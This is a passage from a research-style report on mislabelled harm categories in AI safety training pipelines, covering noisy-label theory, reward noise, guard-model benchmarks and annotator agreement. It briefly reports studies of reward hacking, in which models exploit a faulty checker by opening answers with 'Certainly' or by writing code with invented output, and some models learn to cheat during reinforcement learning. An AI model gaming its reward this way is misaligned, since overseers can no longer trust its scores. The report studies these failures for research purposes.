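The guarantee also assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. That isn't true in the 1,000-request example, where some self-harm requests are labeled "illicit" but no illicit requests are labeled "self-harm". Menon and colleagues give a more general formula, which in this case becomes η̄(x) = 0.8 × η(x). The majority label is still right for clear cases, but it can be wrong for ambiguous ones. A request with a 60% chance of belonging to self-harm gets that label only 48% of the time, so a model that follows the majority applies the wrong rules to it.

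The guarantee is also weaker when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a developer thinks that failing to support someone in crisis is four times as bad as offering unneeded support. The model should then offer support whenever the chance that a request is about self-harm is above 1/5. If a fifth of the self-harm labels and a fifth of the other labels are flipped, even a request with no connection to self-harm gets the self-harm label a fifth of the time. A model that kept the 1/5 cut-off would offer support to anyone whose request had the slightest chance of being about self-harm. The right cut-off for the noisy labels would be 0.32, but the developer needs to know the flip rate to calculate it.

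With more than two categories, the effect of labelling errors depends on whether any single wrong label can outnumber the right one. This is less likely when the errors are spread over seven other categories than when they all go to one. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this with a small text classifier trained on about 2,800 messages, such as support tickets, that a language model had written and labelled. They replaced 20% of the labels with wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points when they chose the wrong labels at random, and by 7.4 points when each category's errors all went to the category most easily confused with it. Replacing 10% at random made no detectable difference.

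These are single training runs, and the design can't separate the effect of concentrating errors in one category from the effect of choosing a category that is easily confused with another. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by about four to one in both runs, but this did not prevent the loss, perhaps because a guarantee about unlimited data need not hold for a few thousand examples.

### When the labeller is another model

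In most of the pipelines described above, the labeller is a language model, which tends to give the same request the same label each time. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that the usual theory of label noise doesn't fit this situation, because the chance of a wrong label for any given request is either 0 or 1. By Menon and colleagues' condition, the model would be unable to learn the correct label for any mislabelled request.

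Yet models trained on another model's labels often turn out more accurate than the labels. Lang and colleagues explain this through neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same request. If a mislabelled request has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the model in training (the student) treats neighbours alike, it can't reproduce the wrong label without also getting the neighbours wrong. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and under some further conditions, their bound is

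true error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the share of wrong labels in the category, and *c* measures how closely the mislabelled requests are mixed with the correctly labelled ones. When *c* is 1, any sizeable share of the correctly labelled requests has neighbours among at least as large a share of the mislabelled ones. Suppose α is 0.2 and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, as it would if it had corrected every mistake. With *c* = 1, the student's true error is at most 10%, half the labeller's. With *c* = 0, the bound is 40%, twice the labeller's error, so it doesn't show that the student improved on the labeller.

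Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews, using a deliberately crude labeller that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student corrected most of the labeller's mistakes on negative reviews but kept them on positive ones. Among negative reviews, 11% of the labels were wrong, and the student was wrong at most 4% of the time over five runs. Among positive reviews, 33% of the labels were wrong, and the student was wrong up to 35% of the time. The measured value of *c* was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones.

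For the slang requests, the outcome depends on which requests the student treats as similar. If it learned in pretraining that "unalive" means "kill", a slang request and its plain-English equivalent may be similar enough for the correct labels on the plain requests to carry over. But the student could also learn to refuse curtly whenever it recognises slang, which would fit the training data perfectly. Lang and colleagues make a similar point about a student that sees only word counts, which could copy the labeller exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

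Some evidence from outside safety training suggests that labelling mistakes carry over to the trained model. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports results for a model fine-tuned to find and classify names in text. Of the names this model missed, 79% were in places where the labelling model had also made a mistake. The same was true of 55% of its errors about the type of name.

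Labelling errors in real data may be systematic. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that most methods with theoretical backing assume errors are unrelated to the content of the example. It also reports that a statistical test rejected this assumption for Clothing1M, a widely used real-world dataset.

### When the label also sets the reward

In reinforcement learning, a wrong label changes which responses earn a reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what happens when the checker that gives out rewards makes random mistakes. The outcome depends on

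J = (chance of rewarding a good response) − (chance of rewarding a bad one)

If *J* is positive, the model learns, though more slowly than with perfect rewards. If *J* is zero, it drifts, and if *J* is negative, it gets worse.

Suppose a grader always follows the rules for the label it is given. With scattered errors, a supportive reply to a self-harm request earns the reward 80% of the time and a curt refusal 20%, so *J* is 0.6 and the model should learn to be supportive. In the slang case, *J* is 1 for plainly worded requests and −1 for requests in slang. The average is still 0.6, but training pushes the model towards curt refusals for the slang requests.

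A mistaken category label affects every response to the request, so the most comparable experiments are those that reverse the rewards for all responses to a question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and coding. In one, a Qwen model scored 76% on a mathematics test when trained with no rewards reversed and 72% when they were reversed for 40% of the training questions. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The formula predicts slower learning in both cases, so it is only a rough guide to what a particular model will do.

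Some systematic errors are much more destructive because a model can find the loophole and use it more and more. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write code with invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start did not predict which would happen.

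The model can't exploit a category label attached before it responds, because nothing in the response can change the label. Gupta and Joshi find that input-specific errors that the model can't influence usually reduce accuracy gradually or stay contained. If the model chose its own label and a grader then applied that category's rules, the model could pick whichever category had the easiest rules to satisfy.

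However, the gradual erosion appears in average scores. If 2% of requests use slang, a model could fail on all of them and lose only two points overall. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty coding tests, warns that "averages are the wrong resolution" for checking rewards. The equivalent precaution for category labels would be to measure errors separately for each style of request within a category.

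### Checks that share the label

In shared-label failure, a pipeline's generator, filter, reward and final evaluation all take their rules from the same label. None of them can reveal that the label was wrong, even though the pipeline appears to check each answer several times.

Suppose four checks each miss a bad answer one time in ten. If their errors were independent, a bad answer would pass all four about one time in 10,000. If the checks all use the same label, an answer that follows the wrong rules passes all four whenever that label is wrong. For the self-harm requests in the 1,000-request example, this would happen one time in five.

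A policy might put the request about the sister in both privacy and violence, while the router returns only "privacy". The generating model reads the privacy rules and writes two drafts. One only declines to help find the sister, and the other also gives the number of a domestic violence helpline. A filter like the one in STAR-1, which scores drafts on whether they apply only the assigned policy's rules, gives the draft with the helpline a lower score. During reinforcement learning, a grader with the same privacy rules rewards the bare refusal. The developer then tests the finished model on requests labelled by the same router and records the refusal as correct. The bare refusal scores well at every stage, although none of the stages checks whether the sister is in danger.

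The published pipelines don't go quite this far, because their final tests use other standards, such as Mu and colleagues' hand-chosen response types or Wang and colleagues' guard model. But a guard model that only classifies responses as safe or unsafe would also approve the bare refusal, so an independent check helps only if it can detect the specific error.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found a comparable problem in two public datasets that pair a "chosen" response with a "rejected" one. Developers often treat "chosen" as safe and "rejected" as unsafe. Kumar and colleagues had a separate model judge each response against a written policy. In the first dataset, "chosen" meant only the safer of the two responses, and the model judged 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. In the second, responses could be rejected for being less helpful, and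 the model judged 87.2% of the rejected ones safe. These labels describe responses, so the percentages don't measure how often routers choose the wrong category. They do show that widely used training data can contain a large, consistent fault that goes unnoticed until someone checks the examples without relying on the labels.

A second router may make the same mistakes as the first. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that three unrelated types of model produced the same characteristic wrong programs before any training on the faulty tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar mistakes that their combined judgments were equivalent to about two independent votes. A person who labels a random sample without seeing the router's answers would provide better evidence, as long as the sample includes requests from each of the router's categories.

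### Requests that fit several categories

When a request belongs to several categories, a developer can choose one label, apply the strictest category's rules, or combine all the rules. The choice makes no difference if every category leads to the same response. Wang and colleagues' harassment example, about threatening witnesses, also involves privacy, but the privacy policy would have led to a refusal too.

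Choosing one label keeps the prompt short and gives the grader a single standard. But the request about the sister needs both sets of rules, so a router limited to one label would get it wrong however accurate it was.

Applying the strictest rules protects against someone who hides a dangerous request inside a milder one. But consider this invented message:

> I've been selling my pain pills to make rent. Tonight I just want to take the rest of them.

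A request can involve both illicit drug sales and self-harm. If a plain refusal counts as stricter than a refusal with support, choosing the stricter response leaves a person who may be about to overdose with only a refusal. Ranking responses by strictness works when they differ only in how much they withhold. Crisis support is an addition, so it doesn't fit naturally on that scale.

This method also makes false alarms more common, because a single mistaken label triggers stricter rules. If a router checks eight categories separately and each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, about 15% of harmless requests will get at least one harm label, assuming the mistakes are independent.

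Combining all the rules handles the sister's case well. It runs into trouble when the rules conflict, as in another invented request:

> My son left a note saying goodbye and took the car. How do I see where his phone is?

A privacy rule against locating people without their consent requires the model to refuse, while a rule about preventing imminent harm requires it to help, since finding the phone may save his life. With both sets of rules in the prompt, the generating model has to prioritize one, and a grader that required full marks under both would reject every answer. The message about the pills creates a similar conflict, since Mu and colleagues' rules for soft and hard refusals differ on whether to encourage the user to seek help.

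The developer could write a further rule for such conflicts, for example that danger to life outweighs privacy. Eight categories make 28 possible pairs, though many of those would never conflict. The method still depends on the router identifying every category that applies. If it misses the danger to the son, the rule about danger to life won't apply.

### Where the theory stops

The cost formula assumes that every request has a true category or set of categories. Careful people who have read the same policy disagree about how to categorise some requests, so it's unclear what *C_ij* should be measured against in those cases. The formula also uses one value for each pair of categories, although a curt refusal will do more harm to someone in immediate danger than to someone recalling a bad week years ago. Finally, it adds up the values for individual examples as if each example affected only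 requests like itself. But a model might generalise from a few cold replies and become colder in other conversations.

The shares *p_i* describe the training data, where a developer may have deliberately collected many self-harm requests. Users will send a different mix of requests, so a low expected cost in training does not guarantee a low one in use.

The theorems about noisy labels concern classifiers that choose between fixed options, whereas a large language model writes open-ended text and starts safety training with habits from pretraining. Those habits can matter more than the labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen mathematics model improved by 21.4 points after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. With random rewards *J* is zero, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Llama and OLMo models gained little or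 got worse, and researchers still disagree about the reason. By analogy, a model that already tends to comfort distressed people might keep doing so despite 20 curt examples.

A model's prior habits can also increase the effect of a small number of bad examples. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, six models learned from worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and the other four cheated rarely or never.

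## Benchmark studies of how often classifiers pick the wrong category

Benchmark studies come closest to supplying the confusion matrix required for the cost formula. Researchers run a classifier on texts that already have labels, known as gold labels, and count how often the classifier's labels match them. Several recent studies still use 1,680 test texts from a 2022 paper in which OpenAI described its moderation classifier.

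Most studies score only the decision between safe and unsafe. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. The F1 score is high only when precision and recall both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same scores can be calculated for a single category by treating everything outside it as negative. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, giving a rare category as much weight as a common one.

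*PL-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for Polish, scores whether classifiers pick the right category of harm. It also gives the usual reason most studies omit this score, which is that a deployed guard model mainly has to decide whether to block something, and the type of harm is secondary. A developer doing category-based training would need the score, because that training depends on the type of harm.

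### One classifier, two scores

In this invented test, a classifier sorts 400 requests, 100 from each of three harm categories and 100 harmless ones.

| True category | Labelled self-harm | Labelled illicit | Labelled privacy | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 55 | 38 | 2 | 5 |
| Illicit | 1 | 93 | 2 | 4 |
| Privacy | 0 | 36 | 60 | 4 |
| Harmless | 1 | 3 | 1 | 95 |

The classifier distinguishes safe from unsafe requests with 95.5% accuracy, flagging 287 of the 300 harmful requests and only 5 of the 100 harmless ones. But it puts just 208 of the 300 harmful requests (69%) in the right category. The other 79 flagged harmful requests are cross-category errors, which safe/unsafe accuracy counts as correct.

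Category scores can also mislead. Self-harm and illicit have almost the same F1, 0.70 and 0.69, for opposite reasons. The classifier is right in 55 of the 57 cases it labels self-harm, but it misses almost half of the self-harm requests. It finds 93 of the 100 illicit requests, but 77 of the 170 requests it labels illicit belong in other categories. Only the full table shows that 38 of those 77 are self-harm requests. A pipeline that used these labels would teach the model to treat people at risk of self-harm as if they wanted help with a crime.

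### Right about the harm, wrong about the category

Some real classifiers have a gap as wide as the invented one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained two small open models to read a list of safety policies, reason about a text and then give two answers: whether the text is safe, and which policy it breaks. The models learned from 167 policies in 19 different lists, and the list in the prompt varied, so memorising one fixed set of categories wouldn't have been enough. The reward in training was

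reward = format score × (0.55 × safety label correct + 0.45 × category correct)

An answer in the right format with the correct safety label and the wrong category therefore still earned more than half the marks.

Li and colleagues tested the models on eight datasets. The table shows how the model based on Qwen2.5-7B performed on four of them, chosen because their shares of harmful text differ widely.

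| Test set | Harmful share | Harm categories | Safety accuracy | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI (requests) | 100% | 10 | 97% | 58% |
| T2T (responses) | 60% | 3 | 99% | 90% |
| WildGuard (requests) | 44% | 14 | 87% | 73% |
| Do-Not-Answer (responses) | 9% | 12 | 91% | 90% |

HEx-PHI is the most informative row because all 290 of its requests are harmful. The model flagged 282 of them but named the right category for only 169, so it made at least 113 cross-category errors, compared with 8 misses. ShieldGemma-9B, a guard model from Google, had a similar gap, scoring 98% on safety and 51% on category. Qwen3-8B without extra training scored 98% and 42%.

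The scores in the last row are much higher, but the method counts "not applicable" as the correct category for a harmless text. Of the 939 responses in the Do-Not-Answer test, 854 are harmless, so a program that called everything safe would have scored 91% on both measures without identifying a single category of harm. The T2T score is stronger evidence, but that test has only three categories (sex crimes, violent crimes, and suicide and self-harm), which are easier to tell apart than ten or fourteen.

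A very low category score can be just as misleading. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, scored 7% on HEx-PHI's categories, and another guard model, GuardReasoner, scored 0%. Li and colleagues read the outputs and found that both models could answer only in their own fixed formats. The low scores therefore reflect a failure to follow the test's instructions and are little evidence of whether either model can tell fraud from harassment.

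Training can raise a model's safety accuracy while lowering its category accuracy. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the safety label, Qwen3-8B's safety accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.4% across four test sets drawn from the same sources as the training data, but its category accuracy fell from 72.1% to 66.0%. Both measures rose when the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B.

These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but larger models do not always sort harms more accurately. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compared its own 8-billion-parameter guard model with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 on a benchmark that includes images as well as text. The guard model chose the right category for 2,990 of 3,900 harmful examples, or 76.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3%, so its greater general ability did not make up for a lack of training on these categories.

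*SafeAtlas-VL* also includes a confusion matrix for its guard model. The model correctly classified 88% of examples of risky financial practices and 84% of toxic content, but only 53% of examples about false beliefs and 62% about trade and compliance. Its two most common errors were labelling unfair content as toxic (26 cases) and fraud as a violation of personal property (25 cases).

Together those two confusions make up only 51 of the 910 errors. Errors scattered like this are less likely to outnumber the correct labels, and even in the worst category the correct label was the most common one. But the errors did cluster within some categories. Over a third of the mislabelled examples of unfair content were labelled as toxic content.

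In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between detecting a harmful request and identifying its category. Their classifier gives each request 14 separate scores, one per category, and flags the request if any score is high enough. They set the threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 5% of the harmless requests in their own test. At that threshold, it caught 1,162 of 1,479 harmful requests, or 78.6%. When they counted only the score for the request's labelled category, it caught 1,114, or 75.3%.

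Only 48 of the requests the classifier caught, about 4%, were caught solely under a wrong category. Nearly half of those were sexual-content or illegal-activities requests. The classifier caught 83 sexual-content requests under any category and 71 under the correct one. For illegal activities, the counts were 84 and 73. Ovalle and colleagues attribute these gaps to overlap with neighbouring categories such as sex crimes and fraud. For self-harm, the counts were 70 and 69.

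A 4% error rate seems inconsistent with the HEx-PHI result, where at least 40% of the flagged requests had the wrong category. Part of the difference comes from scoring: Li and colleagues' model has to pick one category, while the Iris classifier can flag several and is counted as correct if the right one is among them. Its training did little to discourage extra flags, because the examples mostly didn't indicate when a request did *not* belong to a related category. A pipeline that used only the highest of the 14 scores could mislabel more requests than these figures suggest.

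The Iris classifier was also trained on its 14 categories, and its developer wrote the test to match the same policy. The GSPR model received HEx-PHI's categories only in the prompt. The HEx-PHI test is therefore closer to the case of a general-purpose model sorting requests by an unfamiliar policy, as GPT-4o did for STAR-1, though GPT-4o is much larger than the models Li and colleagues trained.

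Whether misses or cross-category errors are more common depends heavily on the requests. At the 5% limit, the Iris classifier missed 317 harmful requests, over six times as many as it flagged only under a wrong category. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) also found that most errors on harmful text were failures to flag it at all, in every model it tested. Ovalle and colleagues deliberately included borderline requests, which are easy to miss, whereas most models flag over 95% of HEx-PHI. STAR-1 began with instructions that other researchers had already collected as harmful, so cross-category errors are probably the greater concern there. Misses would be a greater concern for a pipeline that draws on ordinary conversations.

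Some studies use harm categories without measuring how often the classifier picks the right one. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a very small classifier, with 0.3 billion parameters, to give a safety label and to choose among 14 harm categories. GPT-4.1 wrote the category labels for the training data. If the classifier predicts any harm category, the final verdict becomes "unsafe", even when the safety label was "safe". Compared with the safety label alone, this rule raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation set. The paper reports no accuracy for the categories, and the F1 scores don't measure it, because a bomb threat labelled as copyright violation counts the same as one labelled as violence.

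### Which harms go unflagged

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 systems on 1,400 requests, 100 from each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless ones. The set is meant to be easy, so it excludes borderline cases, and two of the researchers approved every request. The systems had to answer only whether a request was harmful. Broken down by type of harm, the results therefore measure how often systems missed harmful requests in each category, but not how often they mistook one category for another.

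| Category | Average of 24 systems | omni-moderation (OpenAI) | Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality | 66% | 47% | 47% | 82% | 88% |
| Hate speech | 73% | 76% | 42% | 64% | 85% |
| Harmful manipulation | 74% | 38% | 50% | 95% | 93% |
| Privacy | 76% | 46% | 69% | 93% | 93% |
| Self-harm | 78% | 87% | 64% | 67% | 91% |
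| Physical harm | 90% | 95% | 87% | 96% | 98% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 91% | 88% | 77% | 99% | 100% |
| All 11 categories | 82% | 74% | 70% | 90% | 95% |

With 100 requests per category, each system's figure is uncertain by up to about 10 points, but many of the gaps between categories are far larger. OpenAI's free moderation service, omni-moderation, flagged 95% of requests about physical harm and 38% of those about manipulation. Waibl and colleagues call a category a blind spot when a system scores at least 20 points below its own average, and they list 30 such cases across requests and responses.

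A classifier's overall detection rate can be higher than its rate for self-harm, the category where a wrong reply does most damage. GPT-5.2 flagged 90% of the harmful requests but only 67% of those about self-harm. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 65% overall and 38% of the self-harm requests. If a router sent the missed requests to "no harm category", training would teach the model to answer them as ordinary questions.

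The prompt may explain some of the missed self-harm requests. Waibl and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same short prompt, which asked whether the request was "harmful or not". A model might sensibly decide that a suicidal person isn't asking for anything harmful to others, or that a distressed user should get a reply rather than be blocked. The results for responses support this explanation. When the models judged harmful answers to corresponding requests, Haiku flagged 89% of the self-harm examples and GPT-5.2 flagged 95%. Both models could recognise the subject, so a prompt that asked for a category might have produced far fewer misses.

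A longer prompt doesn't always improve accuracy. When Waibl and colleagues replaced the short prompt with a longer one that listed the 11 categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 89.8%, and two other models got slightly worse. The routers in most published pipelines use category definitions in a prompt, so their accuracy may depend on wording that the developer never tested.

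Scores also depend on which labels count as harmful. Qwen3Guard can call a request safe, unsafe or controversial. Its leading score of 95% comes from counting "controversial" as harmful. If only "unsafe" counts, the score drops to 82%, even though the researchers chose the requests for being unambiguous.

Other comparisons of guard models give less detail. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested a range of guard models on 7,232 requests from three public datasets. It was a joint project with NVIDIA, whose own models were among those tested, though Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent. One of the NVIDIA models lists the violated categories from a set of 23, but the comparison reduced every answer to safe or unsafe, so it doesn't show which categories the models chose.

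Most of the evidence is also in English. Ovalle and colleagues tested only English, and a classifier that works well in English can fail badly in other languages. In *PL-Guard*, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano did no better on Polish text than a program that always answered "unsafe". The best category scores came from much smaller models that the researchers had trained on Polish examples. A developer with multilingual training data would need a separate confusion matrix for each language.

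### Mistakes that recur

Words that often appear in harmful requests cause many false alarms. Zaratiana and colleagues read a sample of GLiGuard's errors and found that it labelled "Like a gun?" as violence and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. It labelled a user's question about whether they could "charge people for a newsletter" as "non-violent crime", apparently because of the word "charge". GLiGuard is very small by current standards, and a larger model would probably classify the newsletter question correctly. But no model can reliably classify a fragment like "Her email inbox." without the rest of the conversation, which a router doesn't have if it receives only the last message.

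The form of a request can trigger false alarms, just as a word can. Waibl and colleagues put harmless questions inside jailbreaks, which are texts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and counted the results as harmless because the questions were. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 82% of them. The median was 50% for specialised detectors and 14% for general-purpose models. Part of this gap is a disagreement about policy, since some developers would want to flag any jailbreak, whatever it contains. But the jailbreak text is irrelevant for a router that has to choose a harm category.

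Classifiers also mistake talking about a sensitive subject for endorsing or requesting harm. GLiGuard labelled the question "What is your least favorite part about family gatherings?" as hate and discrimination, and a message from a user wondering whether to ask someone on a date as sexual content.

People have long complained that commercial moderation services make the same mistake, which affects some groups more than others. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits five services from OpenAI, Google (which runs two), Microsoft and Amazon, and concludes that they over-moderate and under-moderate hate speech aimed at groups. It cites earlier work showing that Perspective API, one of the Google services, was too quick to flag counter-speech and posts by LGBTQIA+ communities. Counter-speech argues against hatred and often has to mention or quote it, so it shares much of its vocabulary with hate speech.

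Another set of tests of Perspective API found occasional over-moderation of particular groups but no systematic bias. *Lost in Moderation* points out that those tests left out dialects and implicit hate speech, which conveys contempt without using slurs. This matters because the two kinds of text reveal opposite errors. A classifier that relies on group names and slurs will tend to flag people who use those words harmlessly and miss people who express hatred without them. Adjusting its threshold would reduce one error but increase the other.

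If a router often labelled one group's ordinary speech "hate", the model would train on refusals for that group's requests in particular.

Fiction led GLiGuard to miss harmful requests as well as flag harmless ones. It missed requests inside long stories, such as one about a novelist whose character discovers a software vulnerability. It also missed requests that avoid explicit words for harm or resemble ordinary writing tasks, such as one for a blog post that presents anorexia as healthy. The classifier relies on surface cues, which leads to false alarms and also to misses when a request lacks the usual vocabulary of its category.

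Rare categories are a further weak point. Ovalle and colleagues explain how this can arise in training. If a harmful example has one label and every other category counts as a "no", a rare category collects a huge number of negative examples and few positive ones, and the classifier learns to give it low scores. But rarity doesn't explain every weak category. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, the guard model got 53% of the 114 examples about false beliefs right and 85% of the 103 examples of defamation. (The numbers of training examples may have differed more than this.)

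Some errors come from how a category is defined. In the distillation study mentioned earlier, a model with 8 billion parameters found only about 14% of the examples in the harmful advice category, and a classifier with 4 million parameters did just as badly. Since a model two thousand times larger did no better, the study attributes the failure to the category's definition. Harmful advice about drugs, for example, resembles both harmless advice and a drugs offence. A larger router would not help with a category like this, but a clearer content policy might. The study also found that violent and non-violent crime were confused in both directions, because many crimes contain elements of both even though the categories are clear enough.

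Developers can also define similar-sounding categories differently. ShieldGemma covers only four kinds of harm, and in *BELLS-O* its smallest version flagged 52% of the requests about physical harm but none of those about privacy or cyber attacks. Privacy isn't one of the four, so missing those requests doesn't show that the classifier works badly. "Integrity and quality", the hardest category in *BELLS-O*, includes a request for ways to take credit for a colleague's ideas. Many developers would let a model answer that request with a brief note of disapproval, so a classifier trained on their policies would be marked wrong for allowing it.

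### How test sets differ from training data

Ovalle and colleagues measured how much these differences in policy affect test scores. They collected 5,582 requests from four public benchmarks and had two large models judge each one under their own content policy. For 16% of the requests, both models' judgments differed from the benchmark's label. The figure was 10% for OpenAI's moderation set and 42% for HarmBench. Most of the disputed requests had been labeled harmful in the benchmark.

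Removing those requests raised the average F1 of every system compared by between 5 and 17 points. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an OpenAI model that reads the policy in its prompt, went from 69% to 86%. Two systems in a typical comparison often differ by less than that. The filter favours agreement with the models that did the filtering, two of which were also in the comparison, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, a public benchmark score partly measures how closely the classifier's policy matches the benchmark's.

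Gold labels can also be wrong under any reasonable policy, and Zaratiana and colleagues found that a substantial share of GLiGuard's apparent errors involved debatable labels. Wrong labels inflate the measured error rate when the classifier was right, but they can also hide errors if the classifier and the labeller share the same misconception.

*BELLS-O* describes a test that overstated one system's accuracy. In an early run, a small model from Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of everything else. Waibl and colleagues became suspicious because another Mistral model had written part of the test. After they paraphrased those requests with an unrelated model, the small model's score fell to 94% while the other scores barely changed. They suspect that a model can pick up on statistical patterns in text written by a related model. Synthetic requests are common in safety training, so a developer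 who tested a router on requests written by a related model could overestimate its accuracy.

Even when every label is right, the share of harmful requests in a test affects how many of a classifier's flags are wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 5% of the flagged requests would be harmless. But only about 7% of the 5,083 requests in ToxicChat, one of the sets that Artificial Analysis used, are toxic. There, the classifier would flag about 338 toxic requests and 236 harmless ones, so a developer who used it to gather harmful requests from similar real conversations would find that about 41% of them were harmless.

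The same reasoning applies to each category. If users ask about illegal activities ten times as often as self-harm, even a low rate of misclassifying the first as the second can fill the self-harm category with requests that don't belong there. The cost formula accounts for this, but a developer can apply it only if the study includes the confusion matrix and not just an average.

Truncation doesn't appear in these results. Ovalle and colleagues gave each test request a single category, and so did Waibl and colleagues. OpenAI's moderation set allows several labels per text, but Li and colleagues' model returns only one. If the gold label for the request about the sister were "privacy", a router that returned only "privacy" would score full marks, and a router that also flagged the danger to her would score no higher.

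## Human labelling studies of ambiguous and multi-category requests

The gold labels in benchmarks usually come from a few people or another model, and people often disagree about how to label the same request. A classifier's label that differs from the gold label is an error only if the request has a correct category.

### Why a request can be hard to label

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests were. Ratings varied widely for a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. Either a psychiatric nurse or someone planning to hurt themselves could ask this. A policy might have clear rules for both people, but a labeller can't tell from the request which of them is asking.

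Other requests have a clear intent but fit more than one category because the categories' definitions overlap. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists hate speech and discrimination as separate categories. A request for a leaflet urging landlords to turn away a religious minority fits both, and knowing more about the user wouldn't change that.

A request can also contain several distinct harms, as in the invented message about selling pain pills and then taking the rest. Both harms are clear, but an annotator who can choose only one label has to leave one out.

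More context helps when the intent of a request is unclear, a sharper definition helps when categories overlap, and only a second label helps when a request belongs to two categories. Most agreement statistics do not separate these cases.

### How often people agree that something is harmful

The simplest statistic is the share of items to which two people give the same label. It can be high just because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

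κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how well two labellers agree after correcting for chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged 1,050 exchanges between a user and a model and agreed on 92.6%. One marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other marked 103. Two people flagging exchanges at random at those rates would agree 77.9% of the time, so kappa is 0.66. The counts imply that both people flagged 93 exchanges and only one flagged another 78, so they agreed on slightly more than half of the exchanges that at least one of them flagged.

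Agreement also depends on the instructions and on how hard the items are. For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators applied fixed rules to 3,000 model responses and agreed unanimously on 92%, with a kappa of 0.83. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on whether requests were safe. Its annotators had a harder task because they labelled borderline requests that a strong guard model had apparently misclassified.

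In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on 81.7% of safe/unsafe labels. They judged each question together with its answer, so a dangerous question with a harmless answer counted as safe. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how well people would label requests alone. In the study of 1,050 exchanges, labels for the requests matched the first annotator's labels for the whole exchanges only 61% of the time.

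### How often people agree on the category

In *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), two annotators agreed slightly more about a request's category than about whether it was harmful, although there are more ways to differ about the category. They checked 500 Arabic requests, with a kappa of 0.82 for harmfulness and 0.89 for the resulting category, one of twelve. Of their 45 disagreements, 28 were about harmfulness and 17 about the category.

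However, these annotators only accepted or rejected a proposed category. This is easier than choosing from a list, and it can hide truncation, because both annotators might accept a label that covers only part of a request.

Recognising a topic is also easier than judging harm. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, measured annotator agreement on requests using alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Alpha was 0.86 for which type of disability a request concerned and 0.63 for whether it was harmful. When the annotators judged model responses, kappa was only 0.09 for the "pity" category and 0.18 for "erasure". Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. A content policy's categories are narrower than topics, so high agreement on the topic doesn't guarantee agreement on which rules apply.

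The most direct evidence on category decisions comes from a Cisco study, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026). Annotators read long written definitions of three categories. For each category, they decided whether each of 392 conversations from HarmBench showed an attempt to cause or obtain the kind of harm defined. Three leading language models did the same task.

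| Category | Conversations that split the three people | Conversations that split the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |

Non-violent crime ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, which leaves many boundaries that labellers can disagree about. Labellers probably agreed more easily about hate speech partly because HarmBench has no hate speech category, so most answers would have been an obvious "no".

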